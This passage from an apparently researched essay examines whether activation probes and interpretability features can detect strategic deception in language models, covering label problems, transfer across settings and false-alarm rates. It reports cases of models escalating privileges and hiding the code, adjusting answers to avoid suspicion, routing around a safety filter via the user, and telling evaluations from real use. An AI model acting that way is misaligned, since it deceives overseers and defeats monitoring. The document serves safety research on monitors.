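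In one case, an early version of the model found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active while it did this. In another case, the model accidentally found the answer to its task through a search that was too broad. No worrying features were active during the search, but features for manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active when the model later widened its margin of error so that its answer would not look suspicious.

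The same kinds of feature also respond to milder behaviour. When a safety filter blocked the model from writing a risky setting into a script, the model planned to have the user add it by hand. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but a second tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. In another case, the model had no tool for deleting some files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt was active, although this was a valid solution.

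Anthropic started from transcripts that the features had flagged or that contained known misbehaviour, so these cases don't show how often a model deceives while the features are inactive. Features can fail to activate when they should, as "starts with S" did on the word "short". A feature also doesn't always make the behaviour it represents more likely. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse to keep searching for passwords and similar credentials. This is more of a problem for steering than for monitoring, because a feature can be a useful warning sign whether it encourages the behaviour or suppresses it.

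A model may also represent the difference between tests and real use. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. A monitor that works in evaluations could therefore depend on a signal that is absent in real use. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and possibly harder to monitor.

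### Whether the labels are right

All these tests require someone to sort the examples into honest and deceptive ones. Smith and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that anyone can yet do this for strategic deception.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, and a detector that recognises its answers might miss a model that plans its lies. In another case, a monitor penalised a model for mentioning nationality, so the model learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically. It might be hiding its reasons, or it might simply have picked up a way of writing.

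The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, it plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When asked, larger, newer models mostly found MASK's scenarios implausible, and when Gemini had to guess who would write such a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that the question itself may have prompted the suspicion. But the insider trading test on which Apollo's probes did so well also casts the model as a trading bot, so those probes may have learned to recognise a model playing a deceptive character.

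Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK characters, telling the model to stop role-playing was nearly always enough to change its answer. They suggest that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, so that its answers about itself were false but honest. A researcher who had established Gemini's belief in another conversation would have labelled those answers lies.

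To get around these problems, researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false and ignore its intentions. They would still have to find out what it believes, and role-play would still be hard to classify. They could also rely on the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, they can label its answer deceptive with little doubt. But this method labels deceptive answers as honest when the model doesn't write out its plan, so researchers can't use it to test whether a probe would detect them.

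AgentDecept avoids the problem by judging only whether a report misleads, given what the agent had seen. This is a sensible target for anyone who has to rely on such reports, since a false one does harm whatever caused it. Smith and colleagues' objection applies when somebody cites a high score on such a test as evidence that a probe would detect a model with plans of its own. They argue that nobody can currently show that the probe works, not that it would fail.

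### Whether there is anything consistent to detect

Even with perfect labels, a detector can work in new settings only if something is the same each time a model deceives. Smith and colleagues describe several possibilities. In the easiest case, the model has a feature that must be active whenever it deceives. The common element could also be outside the activations, such as a written plan. Current models have difficulty carrying out a complicated deception without writing one, and a monitor can read it.

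At the other extreme, a program could look up every response in an enormous table. Some of the responses might deceive people, but nothing inside the program would distinguish them from the rest. No real model works like that, so Smith and colleagues add the more realistic case of a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although each one results from the search and no part of the program represents them. Deception could similarly be a regular pattern in a model's behaviour without having a common internal cause.

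The evidence so far lies between these extremes. The shared component between instructed and spontaneous deception, the overlap among targeted probes and the features in Claude all suggest that models don't handle every deception separately. But the reversed scores on Liars' Bench are evidence against a single signal that is easy to find. None of this evidence comes from undisputed cases of strategic deception, so the question remains open for the cases that worry Smith and colleagues most.

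### From concepts to monitors

A monitor for deception can be reliable even if the model has no single concept of deception, because the monitor only has to be reliable in the settings where someone uses it. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of a dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Suppose a company's chatbot only handles refunds. A probe trained on refund conversations might detect only false claims to have sent money. Such claims are a correlate of deception, and detecting them may be all the company needs.

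If the company lets the chatbot negotiate prices, the chatbot's new lies may lack the signal that the probe detected in its lies about refunds. The probe's record on refunds gives no reason to expect the signal to persist. Trusting the probe in a new setting requires evidence that the signal stays the same under that kind of change. Transfer tests provide this evidence only for changes like those they include. For example, a probe's successful transfer from history to geography does not show that it will transfer from instructed lies to spontaneous ones.

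A model could also have an excellent concept of deception and still be hard to monitor. The concept should be active when the model summarises a detective novel or warns a user about a scam, even though it isn't deceiving anyone, which is why Anthropic had to discard so many of its flagged transcripts. To detect that the model itself is deceiving someone, the probe has to distinguish who has which role, as with John loving the girl and the girl loving John.

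A monitor might also rely on one ingredient of deception instead of the whole concept. A liar has to say one thing while representing another as true. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe suggests that a signal for truth can still work after a change of role, but the reversal in Gemma makes it less certain that one keeps working through a long conversation. A signal for false statements would also miss deception by omission, in which everything the model says is true.

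### One probe, many probes or varied training

If different deceptions leave different signals, an operator could run many narrow probes and raise an alarm whenever any of them responds. The price is more false alarms. If each of *n* probes has a false-alarm rate of *f* and their errors are independent, the chance that an honest response sets off at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 16 probes each have a 1 percent false alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags an honest response is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15 percent. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 responses are deceptive. A general probe with a 1 percent false alarm rate that catches half of them gives 5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If the 16 probes together catch 9, they also give about 1,480 false alarms. Whether the four extra catches are worth the work of checking the additional false alarms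 depends on how much harm a missed deception can do.

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but they also make the probes miss more deception. To keep the combined false-alarm rate of the 16 probes at 1 percent, each probe's rate can be no higher than 0.063 percent. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves with the same spread, and deceptive responses score 3.5 standard deviations higher on average. A probe with a 1 percent false-alarm rate then detects 88 percent of the kind of deception it targets, compared with 61 percent at the stricter threshold.

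The combined false alarm rate would realistically be highest if the probes' errors were independent, but related probes will often raise false alarms on the same responses. If the targeted probes behaved like four independent ones, in line with the four groups that Natarajan and colleagues found, the combined rate would be about 4 percent. If they all made the same errors, the rate would stay at 1 percent, but the extra probes would probably catch few additional deceptive responses.

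The same calculation applies to one probe that checks every turn of a long task. The runs in AgentDecept averaged 16 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per turn would again produce a false alarm in about 15 percent of honest runs. The published AUC of 0.979 implies that the figure was at most about 2.6 percent, because 81 percent of the runs with falsification scored too low to set off the alarm at the 1 percent threshold. False alarms must therefore cluster in a few runs, or the turns that Zhang and colleagues used to set the threshold were harder than those in the test.

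An operator could choose one probe to suit the situation instead of running every probe at once. Moustafa and colleagues propose a system that recognises the type of context and passes the activations to a specialised probe. This would avoid most of the extra false alarms, but the part that recognises the context has its own transfer problem, because it will still choose a probe in a setting unlike any it was trained on. Targeted probes make most sense for an organisation that knows which kind of deception it is worried about, such as a model hiding what it can do.

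The third option is to train a single probe on deliberately varied contexts. The experiments with artificial pictures support this, since networks learned to handle new combinations from more varied examples, not from more examples of the same kind. The success of von Klinski and colleagues' probe also supports it, since the training data included instructions to give wrong answers. But when Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of inventions, omissions and exaggerations, the mixture was never the best training set for any of the four tests, and at the early layer it was the worst on average.

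That result is weaker evidence against varied training data than it looks, because the mixture varied the type of lie but came entirely from one synthetic dataset that differed greatly from the tests. Varying the setting as well might help more, with lies told under instruction, under pressure and for gain, on many subjects, and in both short answers and long tasks. The honest examples have to vary just as much. If the training data contain no honest fiction, honest refusals or honest discussions of fraud, a probe can do well on them by treating all three as signs of deception.

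A probe trained on varied examples can still add up several unrelated signals, as in the perpendicular version of the door example. To rule this out, researchers would have to leave whole settings out of training, such as every negotiation or every task with tools, and measure how many deceptions the probe catches there without changing its threshold. If it does well in many omitted settings, an operator has some reason to trust it in a new one. A probe that does well only in the settings it was trained on may still be a good monitor for those, but the operator needs a way to notice when the model is in a different setting.
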